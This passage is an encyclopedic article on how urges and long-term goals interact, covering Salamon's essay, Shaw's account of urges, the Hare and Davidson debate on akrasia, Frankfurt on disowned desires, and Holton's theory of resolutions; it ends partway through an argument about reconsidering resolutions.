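# Urges and goals: how momentary impulses and long-term aims interact in rational agents

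## What urges and goals are

A smoker can want a cigarette now and also want to have quit by spring. The desire for the cigarette is an urge, which is a felt pull toward an action that arises without deliberation and usually passes soon. Having quit by spring is a goal if the smoker has adopted it as an aim. A goal is a future outcome that an agent represents to itself, has adopted, and uses to guide its actions over time. An agent is anything that acts on aims and information, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. Philosophers ask which an agent should follow when an urge and a goal conflict, economists model the conflict, and psychologists try to measure it.

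Anna Salamon's essay *Urges vs. Goals* (2012), published on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, distinguishes two things people call "wanting". Urges are "concrete emotional pulls" that fast, automatic processes produce, such as the pull toward a steaming cup of cocoa on the table. Goals are what people tell themselves they are aiming at when they think and plan in words, such as exercising three times a week. Salamon gives the example of Joe, a student who studies long hours and prides himself on his drive to make something of himself. During those hours he often looks out of the window, doodles, or lets his mind wander as he reads. He also never got around to reading a link someone sent him about which college majors lead to the highest lifetime earnings. Salamon thinks Joe may still care a good deal about success, and that his behavior seems puzzling because the same word covers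 both urges and goals.

Salamon models the distinction between urges and goals on one between anticipations, which are what a person actually expects to see, and professed beliefs, which are what people tell themselves they believe. Someone can profess to be good at chess and still avoid any opponent strong enough to test that belief. Similarly, Joe professes an aim but lacks many of the urges that would lead him to pursue it.

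The analogy implies that urges, like anticipations, are close to perception, so they are hard to reshape but also hard to get badly wrong. Goals are flexible, and a person can easily acquire one that is unconnected to their actions, to any good result, or to both. Salamon gives the example of a person who installs Linux because that is the sort of thing a supporter of free software does. Another example is Sheila, who lives on loans from her friends and insists that she wants a job but does little to find one. A third person writes "thank-you notes" on a to-do list and then feels the obligation is gone. Salamon's remedy is to ask what good consequence each goal would have.

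Some people who notice how odd their goals are decide to give them up and live by urges alone. Salamon has watched several try it, and it went badly. For example, a driver getting into a car has an urge for it to work. But without planning, the driver would never want an oil change more than anything else at that moment, so the car would never get serviced. The same goes for keeping a job or learning any skill that is dull at the start.

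Salamon also argues that failing to act on an ideal does not show that the ideal is fake. People are as bad at comparing hospitals for their own treatment as for their parents', and nobody concludes that they are indifferent to their own survival. The same people would run from a tiger, and might fight one to protect their parents. This is a good argument against treating inaction as proof, but inaction is still some evidence. Salamon's own example depends on this, since Sheila's professed wish for a job is suspect because of her idleness. Sheila differs from Joe because she gains from saying she wants a job, which keeps her creditors patient.

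### How far goals and conduct come apart

In the discussion under the essay, Salamon added that people are bad at acquiring urges to take the steps toward their later goals, and that social approval supplies much of the missing motivation. They wear seat belts partly because friends and parents approve, and they neglect safety measures that nobody around them praises.

One commenter replied that this overstates the gap, since people do get through law school and medical school, watch their weight and go for medical check-ups. If goals had so little power, the commenter argued, most people would live like Salamon's unfortunate friends, because hardly anyone does exercises to attach urges to goals. The commenter concluded that strong goals tend to produce supporting urges without special help. On this view, people who ignore an aim they profess often never held it as a goal and merely approved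 of approving of it. Others do hold it, but their willpower is limited and they use it on the aims that matter most.

The law school example is weaker than it looks, because a degree course comes with family approval, and Salamon had already listed degree plans among the things that approval sustains. The general point still holds, since people often succeed at long-term plans in ordinary life, and a theory that goals are nearly powerless has to attribute all of that success to outside support. Neither side had data on how often goals fail.

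Another commenter attacked the analogy, which Salamon had used to explain how a person who does not believe in ghosts can still be frightened in a haunted house. The commenter objected that someone running from the house would still bet against there being a ghost, so their anticipation agrees with their professed belief, and their fear is separate from both. Applied to wanting, the objection separates the urge to eat junk food from the expectation of feeling contented afterwards, and both from the goal of eating well. This weakens the claim that urges are hard to get badly wrong, since a strong urge can persist in a person who expects no satisfaction from acting on it.

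Salamon later changed her mind about the other half of the analogy. In *Believing In* (2024) she recalls asking volunteers to write down something they believed, during a test session at CFAR, an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. They wrote "kindness" and "the environment". At the time she took these answers as signs of group membership from people who did not know that beliefs should be predictions. She later came to think that believing in something means investing effort in it, and that this has its own standards of success. A writer can "believe in" finishing a difficult email in three hours, and pace the work accordingly, while predicting that it will take longer. If she is right, some professed goals that look like false reports about a person's motives are better understood as commitments, and should be judged by whether the investment is a good one.

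In *Ayn Rand's model of "living money"* (2024), Salamon guesses at why some of these commitments move people to act and others do not. Conscious planning "earns" willpower when its projects meet a person's more basic needs, and uses it up when they do not. Someone may use up willpower on a string of disappointing first dates, then regain it and more on finding a good partner. In this model, burnout is the state of having run out of willpower. Salamon calls it an oversimplified toy model with anecdotal support. It fits the commenter's observation that some goals attract urges on their own, but adds the condition that those goals must sometimes meet the person's more basic needs.

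A more radical reply to the question about Joe is that there is no further fact about whether he "really" values success. *Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good* (2012) proposes that desiring a thing, valuing it and believing it good are almost the same state. Each is a matter of what a person tends to choose and feel, and which outcomes they are sorry or glad about. Joe has part of that pattern, because he puts in the hours and takes pride in them, but lacks another part, because his attention drifts. The proposal works well for considered wants. It works poorly for a person trying not to laugh at someone else's embarrassment, who feels a strong pull toward laughing but need not value it at all.

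### The parts of an urge

The most developed philosophical account of urges is Ashley Shaw's *Urges* (2024), whose central example is a suppressed laugh. Its other examples include hunger, itches, the habitual urge to check a phone, and the impulses to flee a predator or to embrace a loved one after a long separation. These urges share four features. They prompt behaviour, people can feel them, and they can persist despite attempts to control them. They also do not result directly from a decision or from reasoning. Nobody can simply choose to have an urge, although people can cultivate inclinations over time.

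Shaw then distinguishes three things in a person holding back a laugh: activity that will end in laughter unless something intervenes, the person's exercise of control over that activity, and the experience of being pushed toward laughing. Shaw identifies the urge with the activity. Only the activity explains why the person would laugh if control failed. It is also what the person resists, since someone holding back a laugh is trying to stop the laugh, not to alter an experience. Finally, identifying the urge with the activity lets psychologists investigate whether some urges are unconscious, whereas identifying it with the experience would rule out unconscious urges by definition.

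Some researchers would rule out unconscious urges. De Haan, in *Unaware urges?* (2011), a commentary on a brain-imaging model of urges, holds that awareness is a defining feature of an urge. Shaw's reason for keeping the question open seems stronger, but the answer matters little to the conflict between urges and goals, since familiar cases of temptation involve felt urges. In everyday use, an urge is a felt pull, which includes both the activity Shaw describes and the experience of it.

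Shaw says the experience of an urge includes involuntary motor imagery, a faint rehearsal of the act from the inside. A frightened person lying still in hiding can tell that the urge is to run because the imagery is of running. But imagery alone does not make an urge. A tennis player who has practised one shot all day may find herself rehearsing it as she falls asleep, without any urge to play. Shaw concedes that there is too little experimental work to say how the two cases differ in the brain.

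People notice an urge more when they control it. A driver who shifts position in an uncomfortable seat acts on an urge and barely notices it. A person stifling a laugh notices the urge keenly, because holding back the act gives the feeling time to occupy attention. Shaw cites experiments in which people had to suppress an automatic response, such as reading the word "BLUE" when their task was to name the red ink on the page. They reported the strongest urges when the word and the colour clashed. If this is right, people disproportionately remember the urges they fought. They overlook urges that agree with their goals, so urges and goals will seem to conflict more than they do.

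People can control an urge that conflicts with a goal without deliberating first. Shaw describes a climber on a tricky crossing who feels a prick of panic and, after years of training, refocuses at once without considering whether to retreat.

### What makes something a goal

*The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Eleanor Holton, Yael Niv and Jill O'Reilly, 2025) defines goals as "mental representations of desired future outcomes that guide sustained behaviour". It distinguishes a goal from the actions that serve it and from how much achieving it is worth. For example, a cook who has decided on lasagne and finds that the usual shop has run out of pasta sheets can keep the same goal but change the means by driving to another shop.

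Holton and colleagues use a stricter definition of a goal than Salamon does. For Salamon, a goal is something people tell themselves they are aiming at, so Sheila has the goal of finding a job. Under the stricter definition, she only professes that goal, because it doesn't guide anything she does. The stricter definition is more useful, because an aim that doesn't influence what someone does cannot compete with an urge.

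The review also describes a case, from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in which a goal produces an urge, which neither definition would lead one to expect. People take up a game for exercise or to spend time with friends, but once they are playing, the more immediate urge to win takes over. Trying to put the ball in the net gives a player something definite to do at each moment, which "be healthier" does not. The drawback is that players may carry on after the game no longer serves their reasons for joining it.

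Desire is the general word for wanting, whether the want is an urge or a considered preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make some, or feel the urge to if she cannot. She will also find the thought of tea pleasant, keep returning to it, and judge tea a good idea. So an urge can be one effect of a desire that exists before the urge and outlasts it.

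The LessWrong post *Goal-thinking vs desire-thinking* distinguishes goals, which people aim to accomplish, from desires, which they aim to extinguish. Someone with an itch is usually as content for it to fade as to scratch it, but someone who wants their children to be safe would not accept a pill that stopped them caring. This test works for many pairs of cases, but a commenter pointed out that "stop feeling hungry" can itself be a goal, and a person can plan a whole afternoon around it. Whether a want is a goal or a desire then depends on how the person treats it, and a person can treat the same want both ways.

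An intention is a commitment to act or to reach an outcome. It resists reconsideration and shapes later planning. Michael Bratman (1987), the philosopher who did most to develop this idea, treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in as they go. Intentions can settle choices that desires alone cannot. Bratman observes in *Two Faces of Intention* that people sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that attract them equally, and the plan then guides what they do. Holton and colleagues regard goals in their sense as close relatives of intentions, partly because people hold on to both when better options turn up. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) describe how committed an agent is to a goal by stating when it can drop the goal, which makes the idea exact enough to serve as a specification for artificial agents.

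A resolution is an intention an agent forms to withstand urges it expects to have. For example, a smoker might decide on Sunday to refuse every cigarette at Friday's party. If she then smokes freely and intentionally, while still judging it best not to, philosophers call her action akrasia.

Every person is a bounded agent, meaning one with limited time, memory and computing power, all of which deliberation uses. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman builds his theory for agents with "substantial resource limitations" and a need to coordinate. An agent that could rethink everything instantly, without using up any resources, would have much less reason to settle things in advance.

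### Three contrasts that do not line up

In ordinary cases, the traits associated with urges (being brief, automatic and unwelcome) do not always occur together, and neither do those associated with goals (being lasting, deliberate and endorsed).

A former smoker may crave cigarettes for years. Shaw distinguishes an impulse, which is an event with a beginning and an end, from a standing inclination. This partly explains the craving, since each episode passes but the disposition to have such episodes stays. But the craving as a whole is automatic, disowned by the smoker, and very long-lived. A goal, by contrast, can be brief. Holton and colleagues describe a child who spends half an hour building a tower of blocks and happily knocks it over once the last block is in place.

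Someone who sees a stranger drop a bag of shopping may start bending to help before thinking about it. That impulse is as sudden and automatic as the urge to smoke, but the person endorses it completely and might be ashamed not to have had it.

Or take a junior lawyer who trains for a marathon for show, because the partners at his firm run marathons. He chose the goal deliberately, and unlike Sheila's, it governs his conduct. For a year he gets up at five to train. On reflection he thinks the training is a waste of his mornings, so he has a goal in the full sense but does not endorse it.

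An automatic urge can still result from a deliberate choice. In Sidgwick's football example, the players feel the urge to win because they decided to play, though none of them decided to feel it.

Duration and endorsement are therefore only a rough guide to whether a state is an urge or a goal. How the state arises and what it is directed at distinguish the two more reliably. An urge is directed at doing something, and no decision directly produces it. A goal is an outcome that the agent has adopted, and it leaves the means open. This difference doesn't settle which should prevail when they conflict. If people always followed their goals over their urges, the lawyer would keep running, and the passer-by would step over the shopping if she had a train to catch.

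## Whether an urge gives a reason to act, and how it can defeat a judgement

In an example Michael Bratman gave in 1979, Sam is sitting up late with a bottle of wine. Another glass would be pleasant and lift his mood, but it would also give him a headache, and he has an important task in the morning. He weighs all this, judges that it would be better to stop, and pours the glass anyway. If he does so freely and intentionally, he acts akratically. The dispute over whether this can happen goes back to Plato, whose Socrates denied it, holding that nobody who believes a better course is open to them will carry on with a worse one.

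The denial is less strange than it sounds. *Weakness of Will* (2008, revised 2025), Sarah Stroud and Larisa Svirsky's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts with choices that are easy to explain. A traveller may choose a week in Paris knowing that a week in Peoria would be cheaper, because price is only one consideration. But a judgement about what is best overall already takes in price, pleasure and everything else the person thinks relevant. If Sam has counted the pleasure of the wine and still thinks he should stop, it is hard to see what he could be acting on when he drinks.

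Yet most people would say they have done what Sam does. Tappolet (2021), in *Weakness of Will*, adds that people hold one another responsible for such lapses, which would be unfair if nobody could have avoided them. (The philosopher Richard Holton keeps the phrase "weakness of will" for a different failing, the unreasonable abandonment of a resolution.)

### Hare's argument against akrasia

In 1952 the moral philosopher R. M. Hare gave Socrates' position a modern argument. Applied to Sam, it runs as follows:

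1. Judgements such as "I ought to stop drinking" have the function of guiding conduct.
2. A judgement guides conduct only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
3. No description of the world answers that question. Only a command to oneself does, such as "Let me stop drinking."
4. So "I ought to stop" entails "Let me stop", and anyone who sincerely accepts the judgement must accept the command.
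5. To accept a command sincerely is to carry it out, if the time has come and one is able to.

It follows that if Sam can stop and doesn't, he does not really think he ought to. Hare holds that this connection between judgement and conduct is a matter of meaning, so there can be no counterexamples, as there could be if conduct were only good evidence of what people think.

Hare explains apparent cases of acting against one's own judgement in two ways. Some people are unable to do what they think they ought to, like Medea, whose passions leave her helpless. Others use "ought" in what he calls an "inverted-commas" sense, meaning only that respectable opinion would favour the act.

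J. L. Austin argued that temptation doesn't always overpower the people who give in to it, writing that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse." He imagines a college dinner where the dessert is an ice-cream bombe, divided into one segment for each diner. He takes two because he is very partial to ice cream, but he doesn't snatch them or wolf them down in front of his appalled colleagues.

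This shows that people can give in without any frenzy. It doesn't show that Austin's diner could have stopped, since a heavy smoker may also light a cigarette calmly. But the diner would presumably have taken only one segment if the head of the college had been watching, and someone who responds to such pressure is hardly helpless. The example is weaker evidence against Hare's "inverted-commas" explanation, because Austin says only that the diner might "conceivably" be going against his principles. Sam's case is stronger evidence against it, since he made the judgement himself, from his own reasons.

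The last step is the most open to doubt. Hare calls it a tautology, but a patient can sincerely accept a doctor's order to stay in bed and still get up by noon. Hare's best defence is that the alternative looks worse. If judging an act best had no special connection with doing it, he says, acting against the judgement would be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest in the vicinity and picking up another. Bratman similarly argues that, without that connection, deliberating about what is best would bear on action no more than deliberating about what is chic, which matters only to people who care about being chic. So an account that allows for akrasia also has to explain why it seems odd.

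### Davidson's way out

Donald Davidson tried to do both in a paper of 1970. An agent who does *b* acts "incontinently", his word for akratically, if and only if:

- the agent does *b* intentionally;
- the agent believes that an alternative, *a*, is open;
- the agent judges *a* to be the better option, all things considered.

The word "intentionally" excludes accidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* give the example of a parent who decides not to turn on the light while checking on a sleeping baby, then sneezes so violently that their arm flies up and hits the switch.

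Davidson thought it "absolutely certain" that incontinent actions occur. He also found two principles very plausible:

- **P1.** If an agent wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes themselves free to do either, then they will intentionally do *a* if they do either intentionally.
- **P2.** An agent who judges *a* better than *b* also wants to do *a* more than *b*.

Suppose Sam judges that it would be better to stop than to drink. P2 implies that he wants to stop more than he wants to drink. P1 then implies that if he does either intentionally, he stops. Together, the two principles seem to rule out akrasia.

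Davidson's solution turns on the words "all things considered", which appear in his definition but not in P2. Practical reasoning, he suggests, begins with judgements that are relative to some consideration *r*:

*In light of r, a is better than b.*

In light of the headache, stopping is better. In light of the pleasure, drinking is better. Sam can accept both without contradicting himself, and neither entails that one option is simply better than the other. Adding more considerations does not change the form of the judgement. If *e* stands for everything Sam thinks relevant, then his judgement all things considered is still relative:

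*In light of e, stopping is better than drinking.*

The unconditional judgement is shorter:

*Stopping is better than drinking.*

P2 applies only to the unconditional judgement. Stroud and Svirsky compare the akratic person to Hercule Poirot, who may think that the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard is guilty. Similarly, Sam can think that his reasons taken together favour stopping without concluding that stopping is better. Davidson later came to identify intentions with unconditional judgements, which implies that if Sam drinks intentionally, he judges unconditionally that drinking is better.

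Sam therefore avoids contradiction, but he violates what Davidson calls the principle of continence: "perform the action judged best on the basis of all available relevant reasons". The pleasure of drinking gives him a reason to drink, but by his own judgement he lacks a sufficient reason to drink rather than stop, which is why akrasia seems odd even though it happens.

Bratman designed Sam's case to show that this does not go far enough. When a friend asks Sam how he could have thought it best to drink, he replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Nothing suggests that he is waiting for more evidence. He seems to have reached the unconditional conclusion and to be acting against it, which P1 and P2 rule out.

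Davidson could reply that Sam's words fit either form of judgement, and that his drinking shows which one he has made. But then Davidson must attribute to Sam the unconditional judgement that drinking is better, which Sam scornfully denies. The only reason to attribute it to him is that he drinks. Hare inferred people's judgements from their actions in much the same way, and the inference is unconvincing in both cases.

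### How an urge wins

The simplest repair is to stop treating P2 as a law of psychology. Alfred Mele argues that the strength of an agent's want may not match how highly the agent values what they want. For example, a reward that seems close can move people more than they think it is worth. *Strong-willed Akrasia* (Yao 2017) describes a more extreme departure from P2, in which a person in a foul mood works out what the worst thing to do would be so that they can do it.

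A weaker principle can still explain why akrasia is odd. Tappolet mentions Michael Smith's principle that an agent who judges an act best is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. On this view, Sam is irrational, unlike someone who picks up the second-roundest stone. Sam's urge can defeat his judgement without changing it if it moves him more strongly than the judgement does.

Gary Watson (1977) thinks this makes Sam's drinking unfree. He asks why Sam did not resist. If Sam chose not to, or made too little effort because he thought more was not worth it, he had changed his judgement. If he misjudged how much effort he needed, that is a different fault from akrasia. Watson concludes that akratic people are unable to resist their desires. They differ from compulsive people only in that normal self-control would have been enough, and they can be blamed for never having developed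 it.

This argument assumes that nobody can choose not to resist without judging it better not to, but that connection between choice and judgement is what is in dispute. If people can want something more strongly than they value it, then Sam may fail to make an effort he could have made for the same reason that he drinks, which is that the wine moves him more than the thought of the morning does. This removes Watson's reason for thinking that Sam could not have been free, though it does not prove that he was.

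An urge can also defeat a judgement by changing it. Yao imagines someone who has decided against a second helping of ice cream but whose attention keeps returning to the freezer. They remember skipping a helping last week, decide they deserve a second one now, and eat it in good conscience. This is a judgement shift rather than akrasia, because by then the person is doing what they think best.

Tamar Schapiro (2021) argues instead that an urge presses on an instinctive part of a person before the person has decided anything, and that weak-willed people simply let that part take over. They go wrong mainly by ceasing to deliberate, not by deliberating badly. This account fits someone who stays slumped in front of the television better than it fits Austin's diner, since he helps himself to ice cream with some skill.

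### The father and the pistol

Whether an urge can defeat a judgement is a separate question from whether it should have counted in reaching that judgement. Sam took account of the pleasure of drinking. Should he also have counted the mere fact that he felt an urge to drink?

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) imagines suddenly discovering in himself a desire to kill his beloved son. The desire revolts him, and he does everything he can to keep it from affecting his actions. Shooting the boy would satisfy the desire, but Frankfurt calls it "preposterous" to suggest that this gives him even a weak reason to shoot. In his view, a desire by itself gives a person "a problem" rather than a reason, and the problem is whether to accept the desire as their own or disown it.

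His explanation depends on the difference between desires and goals. A fact gives someone a reason to act when it suggests that the act would help them reach a goal. If someone aims to keep dry, for example, rain is a reason for them to carry an umbrella. But desiring something is not enough to make it a goal. The father desires to kill his son, but killing him is not one of his goals.

Philosophers can describe the father's position in three ways. The first is that the impulse gives him a reason to shoot, but his love for the boy and his dread of prison vastly outweigh it. The second is that such an impulse would ordinarily give him a reason, but some rule excludes it before any weighing starts. The third is that the impulse never gave him a reason at all.

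All three imply the same verdict about the pistol, so we can't use that verdict to choose between them. Someone who favours weighing can also explain away Frankfurt's reaction. Perhaps there is a reason, but it is so slight that mentioning it would be grotesque, and people mistake this for there being no reason at all.

That reply is much less persuasive when a person has no reason against acting on the urge. In *On the Rational Impotence of Urges*, Rippon (2014) considers a sudden urge to swallow a harmless stone. If every urge gave even a slight reason to act, a person with this urge and no reason against swallowing the stone ought to swallow it, which Rippon thinks is clearly wrong. He also borrows the case of a man who has an urge to turn on radios, but no purpose in doing so. The man does not seem to have even a small reason to turn on the next radio he passes.

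### Desires about desires

The claim that the impulse gives the father no reason because it is not really his depends on what makes a desire someone's own. Frankfurt first answered this question in 1971 by appealing to people's desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire, or to act on it. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the idea with two addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to want it. The other, Frankfurt's "wanton", has no preference about which desire they act on. Both take the drug, but only the unwilling addict does so against their own will.

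In the lecture about the father, Frankfurt uses the same structure to explain caring. Someone may want to flick away a crumb and be content to act on that desire, but not mind if the desire vanished. Caring about something means wanting to keep wanting it, and taking steps to revive the desire if it starts to fade. People usually have no such commitment to their urges, which is one reason goals outlast them.

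Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire. If an addict's craving counts as her own only when a higher desire endorses it, it is unclear why the higher desire should count as her own without a third to endorse it, and so on. The series either never ends or stops somewhere for no stated reason. According to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), Frankfurt's early reply is that when a person identifies decisively with a first-order desire, the identification "resounds" through all the levels there are. Watson answers that the hierarchy of desires then adds nothing to the explanation, because the decisive commitment alone makes the desire the person's own.

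Reitsma's *How a Modern-Day Hume Can Reject a Desire Categorically* (2013) describes Frankfurt's later, different attempt to stop the regress. A person identifies with a desire if they have a higher-order desire in its favour and are "satisfied" with that higher-order desire, meaning that they have no persistent desire or intention to be rid of it. Since satisfaction is only the absence of an attitude, it needs no endorsement of its own. But people can lack any inclination to change because they are worn out, and Frankfurt accepts that they sometimes consent to their desires "in weary resignation". An addict who has stopped struggling, and has come to want the craving to determine what they do, may then count as identifying with it, even though exhaustion doesn't seem a good basis for calling the craving their own.

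Another objection is that disowning a desire is a kind of pretence. Jech argues that, on Frankfurt's premises, it is little more than self-deception. Reitsma answers one version of this worry well by distinguishing giving a desire no weight in a decision from denying that it exists. An addict who gives her craving no weight may still watch it closely in order to overcome it.

### Can reasons come from desires if urges give none?

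Frankfurt's verdict on the father is awkward for his own theory. As a subjectivist, he thinks all of a person's reasons to act ultimately come from what that person wants or cares about. On this view, thirst by itself gives someone a reason to walk to the drinking fountain. A subjectivist can consistently say that some desires give no reasons, but must then explain what is wrong with those desires without saying that their objects are objectively worthless.

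Reitsma doubts that Frankfurt's hierarchy can explain how a father's care for his son shuts out a conflicting impulse altogether. If caring is a set of desires, those desires compete with the impulse, which is also a desire, and the natural way to settle the competition is to weigh them against each other. The father needs something more like a rule to keep the impulse out entirely.

Reitsma finds one in the father's personal ideals. Suppose he cares about being a good father as well as about his son's welfare, and that a good father would not treat an impulse to harm his child as counting in favour of anything. A person deliberates by first collecting reasons and then weighing them. The father's ideal includes a rule that excludes the impulse at the first stage, so he never weighs it. A pacifist might treat a desire for revenge in the same way. The rule has authority over the father only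 because he cares about the ideal, so his reasons still come from what he wants.

Rippon replies with a dilemma. Reitsma admits that people should sometimes give up an ideal, as when a man with no athletic talent makes himself miserable by trying to live as an athlete. Suppose the father asks himself whether to keep trying to be a loving father. If the murderous impulse counts in that decision, he has to weigh it after all, and the exclusion was never absolute. If it does not count, something other than the ideal already gives it no weight, and the ideal is not needed to exclude it.

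Rippon takes the second option. Subjectivists already let a desire's place in a person's motivation affect how much it counts, since they give special weight to what people care about most. They can also hold that an impulse has no weight if the person does not identify with it in any way. This is consistent with their view that every reason comes from some desire.

This works well against Reitsma, but it covers fewer urges than the title of Rippon's paper suggests. By "urge" Rippon means only an impulse that the person does not identify with in any way. A sudden wish for ice cream on a hot afternoon does not qualify, because most people are happy to have it and expect to enjoy the ice cream. The impulse to help a stranger pick up dropped shopping does not qualify either. Many urges in the ordinary sense, those that arise without deliberation, may therefore still give reasons.

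The argument also rests on the idea of identification, which is where Watson's regress begins. Rachel Cohon offers a rival explanation of the stone example. She holds that odd whims, such as an urge to stick a finger into something gooey, give no reasons because there is nothing good about acting on them. The two explanations conflict over a man who wholeheartedly identifies with his urge to turn on radios and wants never to lose it. Rippon's view implies that he has a reason to turn them on, while Cohon's implies that he has none. Intuitions about him are much less steady than intuitions about the father.

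### When the impulse is wiser than the judgement

Davidson assumed that akrasia is always irrational. Nomy Arpaly (2000) disagrees, and her main example is Emily, a student who has always thought it best to pursue a PhD in chemistry. Over the years Emily grows restless and sad and loses her motivation, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and concludes that she ought to persevere. Yet she has very good reasons to leave, because her talents do not suit a career in chemistry and she is very different from the people who thrive in the program. One day she quits on impulse, still believing that she ought to stay.

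Emily acts akratically, and Arpaly thinks she also acts rationally. Leaving conflicts with her belief that she should stay, but it fits far more of her other beliefs and desires. Arpaly writes, "An agent's best judgment is just another belief." That judgment can rest on a poor survey of the evidence, as Emily's does, and there is no reason to think that following it always makes a person more rational.

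Alison McIntyre had argued along similar lines in 1990. In her example, Huckleberry Finn judges that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he cannot bring himself to do it. In judging this, he considers the owner's supposed property rights but not his own affection for Jim. McIntyre thinks people can be better at responding to their reasons than at stating them, and that an impulse may then serve them better than a judgement.

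Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily thinks her reasons favour staying, and that someone who disregards her own conclusion about her reasons has made a mistake in her thinking, however well things turn out. McIntyre later moved toward this view. In her 2006 paper, she implicitly criticises her early work for neglecting how a person reasons and for treating the rational act as simply the one the person has most reason to do.

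Arpaly and the traditional view are partly assessing different things. Arpaly is right about Emily's action, and the traditional view is right that her deliberation failed. But the failure began well before she quit, when she set aside the signs that chemistry was making her miserable. Telling her to obey her judgement would not have corrected that mistake, and would have kept her in the program.

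Whether Emily is rational also depends on why she quits. Robert Audi, who also defends the possibility of rational akrasia, requires that the agent's beliefs and wants cause the action, not just happen to support it. If Emily had walked out on a passing whim to be outdoors, she would have been lucky rather than rational. In Arpaly's story, however, she is restless because the work is a poor fit for her.

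An urge can be evidence without being a reason, so Arpaly's verdict on Emily and Frankfurt's on the father can both be right. Frankfurt says that the impulses people disown often indicate what else is going on in their minds. The father's impulse might be a good reason to see a doctor, but it is no reason to shoot. Emily's urge to leave does not justify her leaving, but it is a sign of facts that do. If she had treated it as a sign at one of her reviews, she could have changed her judgement first and then left without akrasia.

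## Whether it is rational to keep a resolution after a change of mind

Sam poured the wine while still thinking he should stop. The smoker who resolved on Sunday to refuse every cigarette at Friday's party has a harder problem if she changes her mind at the party. When someone offers her a cigarette, she sincerely thinks that one more would do her almost no harm and give her a lot of pleasure. If she takes it, this is a judgement shift, not akrasia. If she refuses, she acts against her present judgement, which is what made Sam look irrational. So keeping her resolution seems irrational.

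Few people would accept that conclusion. Bales and Handfield (2021) use the Cookie Monster as their example, and call it absurd to say that he would be irrational to keep a resolution he made to resist this very temptation.

### Giving up too readily

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), Richard Holton separates weakness of will from akrasia. Suppose two people are convinced that they should give up meat but go on eating it. One keeps vowing to stop and gives in whenever there is steak, while the other cheerfully admits to being inconsistent and has never intended to stop. Both are akratic, but only the first seems weak-willed. Holton defines weakness of will as unreasonably giving up a resolution in response to the desires it was meant to defeat. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one, would not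 be weak-willed to drink and would be stubborn to refuse.

People ordinarily use "weakness of will" more loosely than Holton defines it. Josh May and Holton later ran experiments on how people apply the phrase, and concluded in *What in the world is weakness of will?* (2012) that several factors affect its use, including whether someone broke a resolution and whether they acted against their own judgement. Holton's definition is therefore best taken as describing one important failing.

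Holton thinks temptation usually works through judgement shift. On his account, as described in Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), people foresee that they will probably give in, dislike the thought of doing what they believe to be wrong, and so change their view of what is best. Once a smoker's judgement favours the cigarette, it can't help her resist, but Holton thinks her resolution can. He analyses the resolution as a pair of intentions, a first-order intention not to smoke and a second-order intention not to let the first be deflected.

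The second intention works by preventing reconsideration. To reconsider a resolution, in Holton's sense, is to suspend it while deciding whether to change it. Rehearsing a resolution means reminding oneself of it and the reasons for it while leaving it in force. The smoker has to rehearse hers because she lights up automatically and must watch her hands. But if she reconsiders it during a craving, she suspends the resolution that was holding the craving back.

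Holton answers the objection that nobody can control their thoughts this precisely by comparing two instructions. People can't obey an instruction not to think of the number two, but they can easily obey one not to work out a long multiplication, because that takes many steps. He thinks reopening a resolution is more like the multiplication, though he knew of no studies that tested this.

Holton also has to explain why refusing to reconsider is rational. Take a young, fit smoker who wants to quit soon. She has a reason to forgo this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to stop today, but not if she has resolved to stop next week. Her resolution seems to give her the reason, yet surely people can't create a reason to do something merely by intending to do it.

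He argues in "Rational Resolve" (2004), which he summarises in his *Bibliography*, that it can be rational not to reconsider either what to do or what it would be best to do. The change in the smoker's judgement is then "not actual but merely potential". She would approve of the cigarette if she thought the matter through, but she doesn't, so she can refuse it without contradicting any judgement she has made. Her resolution keeps the question closed rather than adding a reason against smoking, and people who habitually keep such questions closed tend to achieve more of their long-term aims.

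The habit needs limits. Cohen and Handfield, in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will* (2010), list the ones Holton proposes. It is rational to tend not to reconsider a resolution if:

- one faces the very temptations that the resolution was designed to overcome; or
- one's judgement will be worse than it was when one formed the resolution.

It is rational to tend to reconsider if:

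- the reasons for forming the resolution no longer hold;
- circumstances turn out to be importantly different from what one expected; or
- one made an important mistake in the reasoning behind it.

The philosopher Sarah Paul doubts that anyone can follow this advice while thinking clearly. The smoker must remember her resolution, notice that the reasons for it now look weak, and still regard the question of what to do as settled. Paul describes this as "bordering on bad faith". Holton's defence is that judging what is best overall requires ranking the options, which doesn't happen automatically, so the smoker can feel drawn to the cigarette without having ranked anything.

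Holton's theory helps a smoker who has not yet reconsidered her resolution, but not the one at the party, who has already concluded that one more cigarette would be fine. Her judgement has changed, and the theory implies only that she should not have let it change.

*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) proposes that she can rationally stay resolute by considering her disagreement with her past judgement. If a friend who knew the same facts thought she should refuse, that would be some reason to doubt her view. Her judgement on Sunday gives her a similar reason, because she knew nearly everything then that she knows now and had no cigarette in front of her. This argument is strong when the earlier judgement was made in better conditions, as hers was, and weak when the person has since learned something important.

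### Whether temptation reaches the second intention

A natural objection to Holton, which Liberman develops into an argument, is that whatever tempts people to break a resolution will also tempt them to reconsider it. Someone desperate to see the next episode of a series has a motive to watch it and, apparently, the same motive to rethink her decision to turn off the television.

It relies on the principle that if a competent reasoner has what seems to her a reason to pursue some end, and only one way of achieving it seems rationally permissible, it will also seem to her that there is an equally strong reason to take that way. For example, someone with a reason to travel from Los Angeles to New York for a weekend has an equally strong reason to buy a plane ticket, because driving would take too long and stealing a ticket would be too risky.

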